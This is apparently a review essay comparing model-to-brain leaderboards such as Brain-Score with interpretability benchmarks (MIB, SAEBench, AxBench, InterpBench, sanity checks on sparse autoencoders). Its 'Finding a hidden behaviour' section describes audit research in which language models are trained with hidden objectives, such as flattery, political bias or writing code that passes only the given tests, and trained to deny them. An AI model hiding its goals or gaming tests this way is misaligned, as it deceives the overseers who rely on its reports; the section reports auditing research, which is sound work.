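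They describe the loss in the usual direction as modest, but their own summary score suggests otherwise. It combines the forward score F and the reverse score R as

2FR / (F + R)

and it rose from about 20% to 31%. If it combines the averages they report, F must have fallen from at least 44% to about 33%.

The networks with higher reverse scores also had fewer effective dimensions, which may explain much of the gain. In an extreme case, a layer that recorded only whether a picture showed an animal would be easy to predict from IT but would be a terrible model of IT. The reverse score is useful for finding what a network has that the brain lacks, but it should not replace the forward score.

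### What uncontrolled pictures can't show

*Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Behavioral and Brain Sciences, 2023, published with many replies) makes a more general case against prediction scores. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues write that people call deep networks the best models of human vision because the networks label photographs most accurately and best predict human mistakes and brain responses. They argue that none of this tests which features of the pictures are responsible for the good predictions.

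Suppose a neuron responds only to an object's shape, and a network detects only its surface texture. Shape and texture are correlated in ordinary photographs, since things shaped like dogs tend to have fur. If the correlation is 0.9 across the pictures, the network can score 0.9 without detecting shape. Cross-validation doesn't expose this, because the test pictures have the same correlation. If an experimenter instead uses pictures in which shape and texture are independent, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, the network's score falls to zero.

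The random backgrounds in Brain-Score's original pictures avoid part of this problem. But a car's outline still always came with a car's surface.

Language models trained only on text can use a photograph's caption to predict activity in the visual cortex of a person looking at the photograph. Some researchers took this as a sign that visual cortex is organised in a language-like way. *Monkey See, Model Knew* (2025) tested vision models and language models on brain data from four people and six macaques who saw the same 1,000 captioned photographs. The pattern of predictions was very similar in the two species. Macaques have no language, so captions presumably work because they list things in the photograph that visual cortex responds to.

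Bowers and colleagues want models to explain the results of psychological experiments that change one thing at a time to test a hypothesis. They argue that deep networks explain almost none of these results, and that researchers should spend less effort competing to make the best predictions.

A high brain score doesn't guarantee human-like perception outside object recognition. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) took 5,640 pictures that people had sorted into 47 kinds of texture, such as striped, bumpy or woven. For each picture, they calculated which of a network's features tended to occur together, then had a program use these patterns to sort the pictures into 47 groups. The best grouping recovered about half of the information in the human labels. Across 12 networks, how well the groupings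 matched the human labels correlated at −0.17 with Brain-Score's neural score and −0.03 with its behavioural score.

Neither correlation is significant, but with only 12 networks, a correlation would have to be nearly 0.6 to reach significance. The result is evidence against a strong link between brain scores and human-like texture perception, but the test could easily have missed a weak one.

### Replies to Bowers and colleagues

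Some replies accepted much of the criticism but disagreed about what to do next. Summerfield and Thompson (2023), in *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, agree that networks often miss what earlier research has found about perception. They would keep deep learning but use stimuli and tasks that resemble the problems vision evolved to solve, such as understanding a scene or preparing a skilled movement. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) argues, like Linsley and colleagues, that the mismatch is growing as networks become larger and more accurate, and recommends different training.

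DiCarlo, Schrimpf and others replied in *Let's move forward* that a science of vision needs models that work from pixels and a common way to evaluate them. They objected that Bowers and colleagues had offered no better model, and said the Brain-Score community was adding new comparisons. This is a fair answer to part of the criticism, since an experimenter can turn a controlled experiment into a benchmark, for example by using the cats in elephant skin as the pictures and people's answers as the data. But the platform will test mechanisms only if somebody contributes such experiments and users look at those results separately.

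Doerig, Sommers and colleagues gave the fullest defence before the published exchange, in *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022). They argue that the whole approach shouldn't be judged by the failures of current networks. They draw on the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who described science as a set of research programmes. Each programme has a core of assumptions that its members don't normally question, surrounded by a belt of more specific hypotheses that they test and replace.

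Their argument starts from a point about logic. Let T be the idea that networks of simple units are a good language for theories of the brain. T predicts nothing by itself, so researchers have to add auxiliary assumptions A₁ to Aₙ about things like the network's layout and training:

If T and A₁ and … and Aₙ, then O

If experimenters don't observe what a theory and its auxiliary assumptions together predict, at least one of these is false, but it needn't be the theory. When a planet strayed from its predicted path, astronomers looked for an unseen planet before they gave up Newton's laws. Similarly, Doerig and colleagues see adversarial attacks as a sign that current networks lack some mechanism that makes human vision robust.

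Linsley and colleagues found that accurate networks predicted activity in inferior temporal (IT) cortex poorly. They suspected that the training was the cause, and networks trained with help from human judgements predicted it better. Anyone who took the initial result as a refutation of neural networks would have missed this improvement.

People could protect any theory indefinitely this way by blaming the auxiliary assumptions. Doerig and colleagues answer that a programme must keep producing new insights and predictions, some of which turn out to be right. A degenerating programme mostly confirms variations on the same idea. By this standard, designing pictures that drive chosen neurons is strong support for the approach, while a gain of 0.002 from averaging more models adds almost nothing, even if it takes first place.

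### Predicting, controlling and explaining

A tide table predicts high water very accurately, which is all a sailor needs. But it can't show what would happen if engineers built a barrier across the estuary, because that requires a model of what moves the water. Encoding models can be useful in the way a tide table is, for example when researchers want to try out an experiment before booking a scanner. EPFL (2025) lists "digital twins" that help to treat brain disorders among the field's aims.

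An explanatory model should also predict what happens when researchers change part of the system, for example by silencing V4. The Transmitter's *Trading places* argues this and names Brain-Score as an approach that can't replace explanation by itself. Antonello (2026), in *Language Models*, makes a similar point about language research, where encoding models reveal correlations but researchers need other experiments to establish causes.

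Some models have also been used successfully to control neurons, a harder test than prediction, but good prediction doesn't guarantee control. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) report in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* that models with high predictive accuracy on natural images vary greatly in how well they can be used to control neurons.

The fitted weights are one plausible reason. If natural pictures hardly vary along some pattern of activations, the data do little to determine that pattern's weight, and a wrong weight barely affects the score. A program that designs pictures may make the activations vary much more along that pattern, and then even a small error in the weight matters a lot.

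Control is still not a full explanation. The experimenter changes the picture and measures the neuron, so a model can succeed by correctly predicting how one affects the other, even if its intermediate steps differ from the brain's. To test those steps, researchers would have to disturb an intermediate area in the animal's brain and the corresponding layer in the network, then compare the effects.

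### Is the score or the ranking at fault?

Some problems come from the metric and would remain even if nobody published a leaderboard. A laboratory working alone could still mistake a texture detector for a shape detector. If it only fitted weights from the network to the brain, it would also miss the network's metamers and its surplus units. Researchers have demonstrated these faults on real networks, and better tests can address them whether or not anyone ranks the results.

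Publishing a ranking also gives modellers a reason to submit many versions, tune a network to the public recordings, and care about differences too small to mean anything. The evidence for this is thinner. Huang and colleagues showed that this kind of tuning is possible, but the clearest case of people using leaderboard scores to improve an entry is on the Algonauts website, where a team openly used them to choose its mixing weights. Hidden data and submission limits help with this problem but don't fix the metric's faults.

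Bowers and colleagues criticize both the scores and the ranking of them. Their objection to uncontrolled pictures would apply even if nobody published the scores, while their objection to competing over predictions concerns the culture that rankings encourage. The decline that Linsley and colleagues reported is not good evidence against brain rankings, because the networks were built to label photographs and few of their designers were trying to raise a brain score.

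A ranking can also hide the result of a better test. In February, Muzellec (2026) submitted code to add reverse predictivity to Brain-Score, using the Majaj recordings, and AlexNet scored 0.10 in a trial run. Suppose a network averages 0.50 on fifty benchmarks and scores zero on a reverse benchmark. If all the benchmarks count equally, its average falls only to 0.49. Researchers would learn far more about whether the network is a good model of IT from the zero than from the 0.49.

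## How benchmarks for interpretability methods work

Benchmarks for interpretability rank methods for explaining networks, whereas Brain-Score ranks the networks themselves. The network being explained is usually a small public language model, and each entry is a procedure for identifying what its parts do or represent. Most networks have no known correct explanation to compare the entries against. Researchers can instead alter the network and see whether it behaves as the explanation predicts, or test whether the explanation is useful, for example for changing what the network writes. They can also build a network whose workings they already know and check the explanation against those.

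Interpretability researchers haven't settled on one test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, proposes a common framework for evaluating claims about what happens inside networks and lists benchmarking among the open problems.

### Finding a circuit

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) has two public leaderboards, one for methods that find circuits and one for methods that find where a network stores a particular quantity. A typical language model consists of attention heads, which move information between words, and blocks of ordinary units, which process it at each word. A circuit here consists of some of these components and some of the connections between them.

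In one of MIB's tasks, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the right answer is Mary. The other tasks are two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. Researchers had already studied the first two tasks heavily, and Mueller and colleagues added the last two partly to check that earlier progress wasn't confined to familiar examples. They used four language models, from GPT-2 Small, with 117 million weights, to Llama 3.1, with 8 billion.

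To test a proposed circuit, the scoring program runs the model on the original sentence but replaces the activations outside the circuit with those from a second sentence, such as one with the names swapped. This is called activation patching. If the circuit computes the answer, the model should still output "Mary".

Let m be the score the model gives Mary minus the score it gives John. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

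f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

where N is the whole network and ∅ is the empty circuit, with everything patched. Suppose m is 4 for the whole network. With everything patched, the model is in effect reading the other sentence, so m might be −4. If a circuit with 10% of the connections gives an m of 2, its faithfulness is 6/8, or 0.75. Faithfulness can also exceed 1, because some components push the model towards the wrong answer and a circuit may leave them out. If half of the connections give an m of 6, for example, faithfulness is 10/8, or 1.25.

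A method could look better or worse depending on the size of circuit it was asked for. Entrants therefore supply circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the connections, or a list of importance scores from which the program builds them. The program then draws a curve of faithfulness against size and computes two numbers. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. In our example, with only four sizes:

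| Share of connections | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Distance from 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

If we join the points with straight lines, the areas are

CPR = 0.1 × 0.375 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.125 = 1.0

CMD = 0.1 × 0.625 + 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.225

The small circuit's shortfall and the large circuit's excess cancel in the CPR, but both count against the method in the CMD. The CPR is more useful for finding the parts that help the model answer correctly, and the CMD for explaining everything the model does on the task, including what works against the right answer.

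The most direct way to find a circuit is to patch each connection in turn and see how much m changes, but a large model has too many connections for this. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change that patching would make to each activation by m's sensitivity to that activation. The estimate can be poor because the sensitivity may change as the activation does, so a refined version averages the sensitivity over several points between the two inputs.

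The refined version, applied to connections, had the best results on average. These are some of the CMD scores:

| Method | Names, Qwen 2.5 | Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 | Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random importance scores | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Attribution, whole components | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| Attribution, connections | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Refined attribution, connections | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

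A method would get a CMD of 0.75 if half of the network recovered none of the behaviour, so the random scores are about as bad as we'd expect. Methods that select whole components do worse than methods that select connections, probably because selecting a component includes all of its outgoing connections, whether or not they matter.

Patching every connection in turn didn't always beat the estimates. On the names task, it scored 0.02 for GPT-2 but 0.49 for Qwen. Because the method is so slow, Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, which may have hurt its results. It also measures connections one at a time, and removing several together can have a different effect.

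### Finding where a network stores a variable

The second leaderboard starts with a hypothesis about how the model does a task. For example, the model might add 17 and 25 the way children learn to, by adding 7 and 5 and carrying a 1. If so, something in its activations should represent the carried 1, and the entrant has to identify it.

The scoring program gives the model 17 + 25, but replaces the part the entrant picked with its value from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If that part holds the carry, as the entrant claims, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of swaps that produce the expected answer. Some swaps should leave the answer unchanged, which penalises entrants who pick too much of the model.

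Entrants can pick individual units, which the researchers call neurons, or combinations of them. One popular source of combinations is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Another is distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses the hypothesis itself to learn a suitable combination. Here are some results for Llama 3.1, in per cent, averaged over its layers:

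| Variable | DAS | Neurons | SAE features | All activations at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer, colour questions | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| Carried 1 | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |
| Continent of a city | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |

DAS trains directly on the quantity being scored, so its lead isn't surprising. The SAE result is more informative. In all 16 cases where Mueller and colleagues tried both, SAE features did worse than plain neurons on this average. They used the same learned selection procedure for features and neurons, so a bad choice of labels can't explain the difference. SAEs didn't help locate known variables, but they might still be useful for discovering variables nobody has thought of, which this test doesn't measure.

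Every method did poorly on the carried 1, and the results for the smaller model, Gemma 2, were at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may not carry, or may represent the carry in a way that the methods can't detect.

### The 2025 shared task

The BlackboxNLP workshop turned MIB into a contest in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that four teams submitted ten methods. Judging by the author lists, one team included several of MIB's own authors and two others had eight members in common, so the outside entries came from roughly two research groups. By comparison, 263 teams entered the Algonauts challenge that year. The MIB leaderboards stayed open after the contest.

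One team improved on existing circuit methods by averaging importance scores from several of them, much as the top Algonauts teams averaged models. Its best combination raised the CPR on the names task from 2.30 to 2.43 for GPT-2 and from 1.63 to 1.88 for Qwen. The team that included MIB authors recalculated the importance scores on many random resamples of the training examples and dropped connections whose effect kept switching between positive and negative. Its CMD was within 0.03 of the best attribution method's on eight of nine task-model combinations. On the ninth, its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for the best attribution method.

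A third team scored whole paths from the model's input to its output instead of single connections. Its method did well for GPT-2 on the names task, with a CMD of 0.02, but had a CMD of 0.57 for Qwen. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method clearly won and that the best one depends on the metric. The best existing methods already had a CMD close to 0 on several tasks, which left little room to improve.

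Only one team entered the contest for locating variables. It submitted two extensions of DAS that allow non-linear combinations of activations. For Llama 3.1, the simpler extension raised the score for a city's country from 58% to 70% and for its continent from 75% to 84%, but it didn't help with the carried 1. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough mapping can find a variable that isn't in the model, so these gains need further checks.

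### SAEBench

MIB compares SAEs with other methods, whereas SAEBench compares them with one another. For a list of activations x, a basic SAE computes

h = ReLU(Ax + a)

x′ = Bh + b

ReLU turns negative values into zero. Each entry of h says how active one feature is, and x′ is the SAE's reconstruction of x. Training adjusts the tables A and B and the lists a and b to reduce

‖x − x′‖² + λ × sum of the entries of h

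The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few features, with λ setting the second term's weight. Researchers don't specify the SAE's features in advance, so they label them afterwards, usually by having a language model read the text that activates each one.

Most researchers who propose a new design show that it reconstructs activations better with the same number of active features. One common measure of reconstruction is

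loss recovered = (H′ − H₀) / (H − H₀)

where H is the model's usual error in predicting the next word, H′ is its error when x′ replaces x, and H₀ is its error when zeros replace x. If these are 3, 3.5 and 8, the SAE recovers 4.5/5, or 90%.

But an SAE can reconstruct well and explain nothing. With an unlimited dictionary, it could have a separate feature for every possible x and never need more than one at a time. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, therefore scored more than 200 SAEs, covering seven designs, on eight measures. Besides loss recovered, these were:

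- Automated interpretability. A language model describes a feature from examples, then uses the description to predict which new passages activate it.
- Sparse probing. A simple classifier uses one feature, or a few, to detect a known concept such as positive sentiment.
- Absorption. A feature for words that start with S may fail on an arbitrary 5% of them because more specific features have taken over those words. This test looks for such gaps.
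- RAVEL. The researchers try to change one fact, so that the model places Paris in Japan, without changing another, such as that people there speak French.
- Unlearning. They suppress features to remove the model's knowledge of biology and check that it still does well in other subjects.
- Spurious correlation removal. A classifier that should identify people's professions has learned to rely on gender. The researchers delete the features most related to gender and see whether it improves.
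- Targeted probe perturbation. They delete the features for one concept and check that classifiers for other concepts still work.

Better reconstruction didn't reliably lead to better results on the other measures. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn general and specific features at the same time, came fifth of the seven designs on reconstruction when fewer than 100 features were active. Yet in the usual range of about 40 to 200 active features, they were best on five of the eight measures. They led by 30–40% on absorption and spurious correlation removal. A researcher who looked only at reconstruction would probably have rejected the design.

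Reconstruction quality is still informative. The original design, defined by the formulas above, had the worst reconstruction and also did worse than other designs on most of the remaining measures. Karvonen and colleagues call good reconstruction necessary but not sufficient.

Larger dictionaries also gave mixed results. Going from about 4,000 features to 65,000 improved reconstruction and made single features easier to describe. But absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, and most designs became worse at removing spurious correlations. This second decline suggests that the larger dictionaries separated concepts less cleanly. A larger dictionary also tends to split a concept into many narrow features, so deleting a fixed number of them removes less of the concept, but the researchers saw the same decline when they varied the number deleted.

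The experiments focused on Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights. On Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, Matryoshka SAEs no longer had an advantage at removing spurious correlations, perhaps because the model doesn't represent professions and genders clearly enough for any SAE to separate them.

Brain-Score averages its benchmarks to produce an overall rank, but Karvonen and colleagues do not combine the measures in SAEBench. They argue that any weighting would be arbitrary because the measures have different scales and amounts of noise, and users want different things from an SAE. Their website instead lets researchers plot the measures against each other. They also acknowledge that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the tasks, so the best SAE on SAEBench is not necessarily the best method for a given task.

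### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs directly with those simpler methods. They took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from the published labels of SAE features in two sizes of Gemma 2. For each concept, a language model wrote short texts that included it, and the researchers collected other texts that didn't. Some test texts were deliberately confusing because they used a related word in a different sense.

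A method must first detect the concept. It gives each text a score, and the researchers compute the AUROC, which is the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

The method must then steer the model, which means making it bring the concept into its answers to unrelated instructions. Most of the methods do this by adding a fixed list of numbers w to the activations:

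new activations = x + αw

where α sets the strength. The simplest way to choose w is to subtract the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. Another language model then rates each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

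Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three ratings makes the overall score zero. A model that responds to a request for a recipe only by praising the bridge therefore scores zero.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
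| SAE feature with the published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Prompting, which means asking the model in words to include the concept, was by far the best way to steer. LoRA fine-tunes the model by training a small set of extra weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same article, learns one w for both detection and steering. It was the only method working on the activations that came close to fine-tuning.

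The SAE results depend a lot on which feature represents the concept. Using labelled texts to choose the feature raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, so poor detection was often due to the published labels. But better detection didn't improve steering. The linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect the concept, detected it almost perfectly but steered worse than the SAEs. Encoding models have a similar gap between predicting neurons and controlling them.

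A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 on detection without using the model's internals, so a high detection score is weak evidence of insight into the network.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied directly to AxBench in *Steering LLMs?*. They relabelled SAE features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag their own posts. If a feature was active mainly in posts tagged "baseball", they labelled it baseball. They kept up to 50 of the best matches from each site and required some evidence that each feature affected the model's output. With these features, SAEs steered about as well on several sites as LoRA did in AxBench, but still not as well as prompting.

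The comparison with LoRA favors SAEs, because Jørgensen and Hansen tested the concepts that their features matched best, while the LoRA result comes from AxBench's original 500 concepts. Prompting also improved with the new labels, which suggests that these concepts were easier. But easier concepts alone would not explain why SAEs mostly closed the gap with prompting at including the concept. The selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their old labels. AxBench therefore seems to have underestimated what well-chosen SAE features can do, although prompting is still the better way to simply get a model to talk about a topic.

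### Networks with known circuits

Researchers can test an interpretability method more directly if they have built the network's mechanism themselves. Tracr, a tool from 2023, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so its user knows which components do what. But as Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench*, the resulting networks are very unlike trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and a method could do well by exploiting those zeros.

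Gupta and colleagues instead trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits. They took 85 of the circuits from Tracr programs. The other is a simplified version of a circuit that earlier researchers had found in GPT-2 for the Mary and John task. Training pursued three aims:

- The network gives the right answers.
- When the researchers swap a circuit component's activations between two inputs, the output changes as it would in the original program.
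- When they swap the activations of any other component, the output doesn't change.

An earlier training method had only the first two aims. Its networks gave the right answers, but components outside the intended circuit also affected those answers, so the circuit was not a correct answer key. Adding the third aim mostly fixed this. The new networks also had weights distributed much like those of an ordinary trained network.

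When the circuit is known, a method can be scored on how it ranks the network's connections by importance. Its AUROC is the chance that it ranks a random connection in the circuit above a random one outside it. Gupta and colleagues tested five methods on 16 of the networks. The best was ACDC, which intervenes on connections and keeps those that affect the output enough. A refined version of attribution patching was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC, while the plain version did poorly. ACDC was clearly better than subnetwork probing on these known circuits, although an earlier study that compared the two on circuits people had worked out by hand found no clear difference between them.

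The plain version's poor result may partly come from how the networks were trained. Attribution relies on how sensitive the output is to small changes, and Gupta and colleagues found that this sensitivity was unusually low in their networks. Each network also carries out only one simple algorithm, so success on these networks doesn't show that a method would work on a large language model. Gupta and colleagues argue that failure is more informative, since a method that can't find a circuit in these networks is unlikely to find one in a bigger model.

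MIB includes a network of this kind for the Mary and John task. Refined attribution reached an AUROC of 0.71 or 0.81, depending on the version, compared with 0.44 for random scores. Patching each connection in turn reached only 0.28, although it had one of the best faithfulness scores for GPT-2 on the same task.

### Finding a hidden behaviour

Researchers can also plant a behaviour in a model and ask investigators to discover it. In a 2024 competition, entrants looked for flaws that the organisers had planted in an image classifier. A year later, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model with a hidden objective and gave it to four teams, three of which found the objective. A contest like this is hard to repeat, because people who know the answer can't take part again.

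In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so that they could run the same audit many times with different tools. They trained copies of the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 model to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One copy flatters the user, another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic.

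The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours by training models either on conversations that showed it or on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess to the behaviour, using two methods, one more effective than the other. Combining the two pairs of methods gave four kinds of training for each behaviour, and so 56 models.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most runs it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any was right. The investigator made 16 attempts at each target with each tool, and the tools were ranked by how often those attempts produced a correct guess.

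| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing how the target's answer begins, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools make the target write something other than a normal reply, without looking inside it. The target's training had protected this kind of output less thoroughly, and the helper model tries many different prompts. Without the helper, the tools gave no benefit on average, partly because the investigator often didn't use them. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the investigator never used it.

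Interpretability tools helped mainly against the easiest targets, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. Against these models, the five tools that used the target's activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Against models with the stronger training, the same five tools lowered it by three to four percentage points. No tool of any kind raised success by more than 2.1 points against the hardest targets, which were trained on conversations and had the stronger training.

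SAEs helped little overall but were useful in some cases. One of the easiest target models was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation covered specific laws. The investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting alone, and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, which showed active features for AI governance and criticism of government. With text completion and a helper model, it succeeded in 15 of the 16.

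In other cases the SAE provided a good clue and the investigator missed it. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never checked for cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. AuditBench therefore scores a tool together with its user, so a tool could move up the ranking just because a better investigator used it.

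The planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that arise by accident, because the narrow training that plants them changes a small and fairly readable part of a network. Nobody knows which of the four kinds of training produces models most like a future model with hidden behaviours. If Sheshadri and colleagues had used only the kind that makes behaviours easiest to find, they would have concluded that interpretability tools generally help.

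## Whether interpretability leaderboards would reward the wrong thing

Interpretability researchers have much better data than neuroscientists do, but a less certain idea of what a right answer looks like.

| | Model-to-brain leaderboards | Interpretability benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | Noisy, from a few hundred sites or coarse scans | Exact, from every unit |
| Interventions | Slow, in a few animals | On any unit, as often as needed |
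| Fresh test data | New recordings, which take weeks or months | New sentences or newly trained networks |
| Right answer | The recorded responses | Known only if researchers planted it |

Running the same network on the same sentence gives the same activations, so nobody has to correct for noisy recordings. Scores still vary with the choice of test sentences and with the random starting point of anything the method trains. Interpretability has no equivalent of the noise ceiling. A circuit with 5% of a network's connections might score badly because the method picked the wrong connections or because no circuit that small can perform the task, and the score doesn't show which.

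Even in small networks, researchers have changed their minds about the right explanation. Barez and colleagues describe a series of studies of networks trained on group operations, which are rules for combining things like rotations. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues proposed an explanation of the algorithm these networks learn. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered another. In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that both were incomplete and gave a broader explanation that covers them. A leaderboard that used the 2023 explanation as its answer key would have given the later, better explanations lower scores.

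When researchers plant a mechanism in a network, they know which mechanism is there, but they still have to decide what counts as part of the task. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) give an example in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, using a network built with Tracr, a tool that compiles programs into networks. The network reports what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections matters only because it carries each character's position, which is the same for every input. The circuit needs this connection if researchers replace its activations with zeros, because the position is lost, but not if they replace them with activations from another input, because nothing changes.

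An earlier study tested three circuit-finding methods that replace activations with those from other inputs, but scored them against the circuit needed when activations are replaced with zeros. All three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues scored the methods against the circuit needed under their own kind of replacement, and had every method work on connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

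### Features that look meaningful in a random network

Automated interpretability scores how well a written description predicts where a feature is active. It is popular because it needs no answer key. *Sparse Transformer* (October 2026), which studies a network designed to use few neurons at a time, uses this score as its main evidence that the neurons are interpretable. The network scored 0.866, while an ordinary network that predicts text equally well scored 0.605. Guessing would score 0.5.

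But a feature can score well even if the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They replaced all the weights with random numbers of about the same size and trained new SAEs. In many cases the features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones, though the gap was wider in the smallest models. Scores fell to near chance only when they gave the network random numbers in place of each word.

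A random network still passes on some information about which word it received, so an SAE can find a feature that is active only on "cat". The description "the word cat" is accurate and gets a high score, but the feature comes from the text rather than from anything the network learned.

Heap and colleagues found a difference when they measured how many different words each feature responded to. They used the entropy

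H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of a feature's activity that falls on each word. A feature that responds only to "cat" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four words has an entropy of 2. In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as we'd expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random networks it stayed low. A benchmark could report this number beside the automated score, though a feature that responds to many words isn't necessarily abstract.

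Leaderboard entrants would normally work on trained networks, so a closer test is to keep the trained network and randomise part of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested three versions. The first fixed A, the table that computes the features, at random values. The second did the same with B, the table that rebuilds the activations, and the third let B change only slightly from its random start. They trained the rest of each SAE as usual.

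These SAEs came close to fully trained ones on several of SAEBench's measures. They scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs, 0.69 compared with 0.72 on detecting known concepts with one feature, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on RAVEL, which tests whether one fact can be changed without changing others.

However, most of the close matches come from the SAEs in which B could still change, as long as each column kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. A column at that limit can have a learned part of size 0.6 for a random part of size 0.8, so training could add quite a lot. With B fixed, the SAE explained 58% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for a trained SAE, and scored about 0.6 on RAVEL.

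Concept detection is the measure with the clearest problem, because even an SAE with B completely fixed could match a trained one on it, scoring 0.70. The SAEs had 73,728 features, so some will line up with almost any concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations, which they made by mixing 3,200 known features into lists of 100 numbers, with about 20 features active at a time. When every feature was equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; one recovered only 3. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the others recovered 7–9%.

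One of the three that failed was the Matryoshka design, which scored highest on five of SAEBench's eight measures. Matryoshka SAEs are meant for features that come in general and specific versions, but the planted features were independent of one another, so the artificial test may have been unfair to this design. Still, leaderboards based on SAEBench and on planted features would have ranked different designs first.

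### Circuits and what replaces the rest of the network

A circuit's faithfulness depends on what researchers put in place of the parts they remove. Miller and colleagues re-examined the best-known circuit in GPT-2, which completes the sentences about Mary and John. Its discoverers had replaced the other components' activations with averages over similar sentences, and reported that the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name.

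The figure rose substantially when Miller and colleagues removed individual connections instead of whole components, and fell when they used activations from another sentence instead of an average. Some combinations of choices gave more than 100%, and others gave less than zero, meaning the circuit assigned a higher probability to the wrong name than to the right one.

Even the order of the arithmetic affected the score. Suppose the full model scores the right name 4 points above the wrong one in one sentence and 1 point above it in another, while the circuit's gaps are 3 and 2. If we average the points first, the circuit recovers 2.5/2.5, or 100%, of the full model's gap. If we work out a percentage for each sentence and then average, we get (75% + 200%)/2, or 137.5%. For a few real sentences the percentage was in the tens of thousands, because the full model scored the two names almost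 equally.

Miller and colleagues found that no two of the seven earlier studies they examined had used the same procedure. *MIB*, the benchmark with a circuit leaderboard, solves that problem by fixing one procedure for everyone. But its ranking then applies to that procedure, and a researcher with a different question may need another. For instance, Miller and colleagues suggest using zeros to find everything involved in the task, including the parts that lead the model to predict a name at all. They suggest using averages to find only the parts that determine which name it predicts.

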